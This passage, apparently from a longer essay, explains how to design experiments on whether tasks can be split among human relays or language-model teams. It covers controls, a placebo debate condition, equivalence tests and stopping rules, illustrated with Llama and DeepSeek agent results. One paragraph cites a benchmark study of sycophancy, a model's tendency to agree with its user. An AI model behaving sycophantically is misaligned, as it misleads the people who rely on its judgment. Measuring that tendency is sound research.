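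The assumption that the task was split well is also the hardest to support. Experimenters can show that a budget or an interface is adequate on other tasks, but they can't try every way of splitting the task they care about. In this example, a failure with good controls for everything except the split leaves the belief at 64%.

### Controls that should succeed and controls that should fail

A positive control is a task that people already know how to split. The team attempts it with the same software, context limit, message length and budget as the real task. If the team fails at the control too, its failure on the real task shows almost nothing about that task.

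The success rate on positive controls also gives an estimate of f, the chance that a team fails on a task that can be split. If a team solves 90% of the controls, and the real tasks would be about equally hard to split if they can be split at all, f is about 10%. A failure then raises the probability that a task can't be split from 50% to 91%. If the team solves only 5% of the controls, f is about 95%, and the same failure raises that probability from 50% to only 51%.

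The estimate is only good if the controls resemble the real tasks. If a team can multiply 47 by 36, that shows its messages arrive, but not that it can find a way to divide a hard programming problem. For a relay, experimenters could write new problems and first check that one team can solve them with an expert's split. They would then give a second team the problems without the split, because the most doubtful assumption is that a team can find one itself. As in any relay test, the problems should be too hard to solve in a single turn but not too hard for one person working alone.

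A negative control is a task that no team can solve within the rules, so if a team solves it, information is leaking. For instance, the workers may be sharing a file the experimenters overlooked, or the software may be passing on more text than the rules allow.

The table-lookup problem INDEX makes a good negative control because there is a proof of its limit. Suppose the table has 10,000 random yes-or-no entries, the single message may have 1,000 bits, and the experimenters pick the wanted entry at random. If the workers are right with probability p, information theory requires that

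1 − H(p) ≤ 1,000 / 10,000

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty that remains about an entry, in bits. The largest p that satisfies this is about 68%. Guessing would give 50%, and sending the first 1,000 entries would give 55%. A team that gets 90 out of 100 such cases right is almost certainly receiving information in some other way.

If the experimenters don't run this check, a leak could make them think that a short message is enough when it isn't.

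### Messages about a different problem

To test whether the content of a team's messages helps, researchers can replace them with messages of the same length about a different problem, much as some patients in a drug trial take a placebo. If the team does just as well with the replacements, the content of its real messages was not helping.

One could easily test the story that Wentworth heard about the relay by running half of the chains normally and giving each player in the other half notes and code from an unrelated problem. If both halves solved the same number of problems, the successes would have come from individual players who solved a whole problem in ten minutes.

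Sajjadi Mohammadabadi included a placebo in a November 2026 test of language-model teams. The test uses the Hidden Profile design, which the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. Five agents have to choose the best of four candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 on ten criteria. All the agents see the scores on four criteria, which favour a decoy. The other six criteria favour the best candidate, but each agent sees the scores on only two of them. The decoy leads by six points on the scores each agent sees, but the best candidate leads by 38 points to 32 when all the scores are counted.

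The agents were copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B, and they worked on 200 problems:

| Method | Correct choices | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One call with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Five separate votes | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Debate over three rounds | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from other problems | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Random choice | 25.0% | – |

The debate more than doubled the score of five separate votes, but the agents did slightly better in the placebo, where the messages they read were about other problems. Without the placebo, the debate might have looked like a partial success. The mismatched messages probably helped because they made the agents less sure of the decoy. When an agent's four colleagues all named the decoy, it switched to another candidate 4% of the time in the real debates and 63% of the time with mismatched messages. An agent that drops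 the decoy and then guesses will be right more often than one that agrees with its colleagues.

The team of agents failed because it lacked either the skill to share the right facts or an instruction that made it do so, not because of a limit in principle. Each agent needed to pass on only eight numbers, the scores of four candidates on two criteria, which fit in one line of text. Yet all five agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of the problems. The model could also do the comparison, since a single call with the full evidence was nearly always right. An obvious fix to test is to require every agent to start by listing its scores.

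A more capable model did not fix the failure. In a smaller run of 50 problems, DeepSeek-R1 14B chose correctly every time when it had all the evidence, but never when the evidence was split. About 94% of the text it produced was private reasoning that the other agents couldn't read.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi designed Hidden Profile as a positive control, reasoning that finding no benefit from communication is informative only if the experiment could have found one. By that standard, this Llama team's failures on other tasks are weak evidence that those tasks can't be split. A team that succeeds on 18% of tasks that can be split has an f of 82%, so a failure raises the probability that a task can't be split from 50% to only 55%.

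The placebo was flawed because it used 48% more tokens than the real debate, and because the same four candidate names appeared in every problem, which could make the mismatched messages seem relevant. The models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. On ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where all the Llama agents saw the same text, the debate scored 56.7% and the placebo 55.0%. With 250 questions, a gap this small could be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out a real effect.

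### When no difference is a finding

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be hard to explain if there were no difference. A small or noisy experiment will usually find no significant difference even when a real one exists. *Equivalence tests* reverse the burden of proof, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. Experimenters first choose the smallest effect that would matter to them, then must show that the true difference is smaller than this in both directions, using one test for each. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that distance of zero.

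*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) shows why the distinction matters. It tests whether position affects the results of a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. In free-form answers to 196 items, the model Qwen3-4B showed a difference of 0.7 percentage points, and an equivalence test found that the effect was within 4.5 points of zero. The data were also about 12 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one, which would raise the probability of no effect from 50% to 92%. In a multiple-choice version with fewer items, the same model showed a difference of 7.8 points in the other direction. That result was not significant either, but its margin was 15.2 points, so the paper rightly calls it unresolved.

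Many experiments on teams of models belong in the unresolved group. On the exam questions, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi estimated that the debate scored 1.5 points below a vote among separate samples with the same number of tokens (95% interval −6.5 to +3.5 points). This rules out an advantage of more than 3.5 points for the debate, but the debate could be several points worse. The paper therefore describes the result as a bound and doesn't claim that the two methods perform equally well.

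Experimenters who don't want to defend a particular margin can report the smallest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. For the debate, a rough calculation from the published interval gives 5.7 points. Readers who care only about differences of ten points or more can then treat the two methods as equal, while those interested in a three-point difference need more data.

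A margin should depend on the purpose of the experiment. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses a margin of five percentage points because the differences between its main groups of models are 30 to 48 points, and it also reports results for margins of three and seven. In decomposition, a gain of five points may not matter to a company that pays ten times as much for a team, but in Iterated Amplification a 10% improvement from ten copies is enough for the next round of training. For a model that scores 50%, that improvement is five points.

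If two methods both succeed about half the time, an equivalence test needs about 1,700 tasks for each method to have an 80% chance of showing that the gain is smaller than five points. The number of tasks is roughly 8.56 × 0.5/d², where d is the margin as a fraction, so a margin of ten points requires about 430. With 40 tasks for each method, as many as Ought's relay had, the narrowest margin the test could confirm with the same probability is about 33 points. Giving both methods the same tasks usually reduces these numbers, because some of the variation between tasks then cancels out.

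A simpler, one-sided test can support the claim that a larger budget doesn't help, because nobody needs to rule out that the extra budget does harm. But the result applies only to the budgets in the experiment.

### Deciding beforehand when to stop

Ought's unsolved chains ended for lack of players. If players avoided problems that looked hopeless, the problems with the largest slowdown may be the ones whose chains ended early. The standard methods for censored data assume this doesn't happen, so they could give misleading results for the relay.

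A better rule is to set the time per problem by the largest slowdown that the experimenters want to rule out. Ruling out a slowdown of up to ten times on a 45-minute problem takes 450 minutes, or 45 turns. The 48 hours that Ought spread over 40 problems would have been enough for six such problems. If the players had solved none of the six, Ought could have said with 95% confidence that such players can solve fewer than 39% of similar problems with a slowdown of ten or less, which would have been a much clearer result from the same amount of work. Testing a slowdown of 50 would take 225 turns per problem, so the 48 hours would have covered only one.

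Testing the results repeatedly as they come in also makes a false positive more likely. If there is no real difference, someone who runs a standard test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches, and stops as soon as the result is significant, has about a 14% chance of reporting one. Experimenters can avoid this by testing only once at the end, or by using stricter thresholds for the earlier tests.

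Researchers should also include in the plan what they will do if the first protocol fails. Otherwise, a believer in decomposition can keep improving the instructions until some relay succeeds, and a sceptic can give up after one attempt. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi wrote down the hypotheses and the planned analysis before the runs, and stored a digital fingerprint of the plan before analysing any results so that readers could check for later changes. The paper labels later additions, such as a larger pool of samples, "post hoc".

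For a relay, the plan could allow ten protocols, each tested on a new set of problems so that nobody can tune the instructions to the answers. If nine failed and the tenth succeeded, the success would still count, provided that protocol kept working on further new problems.
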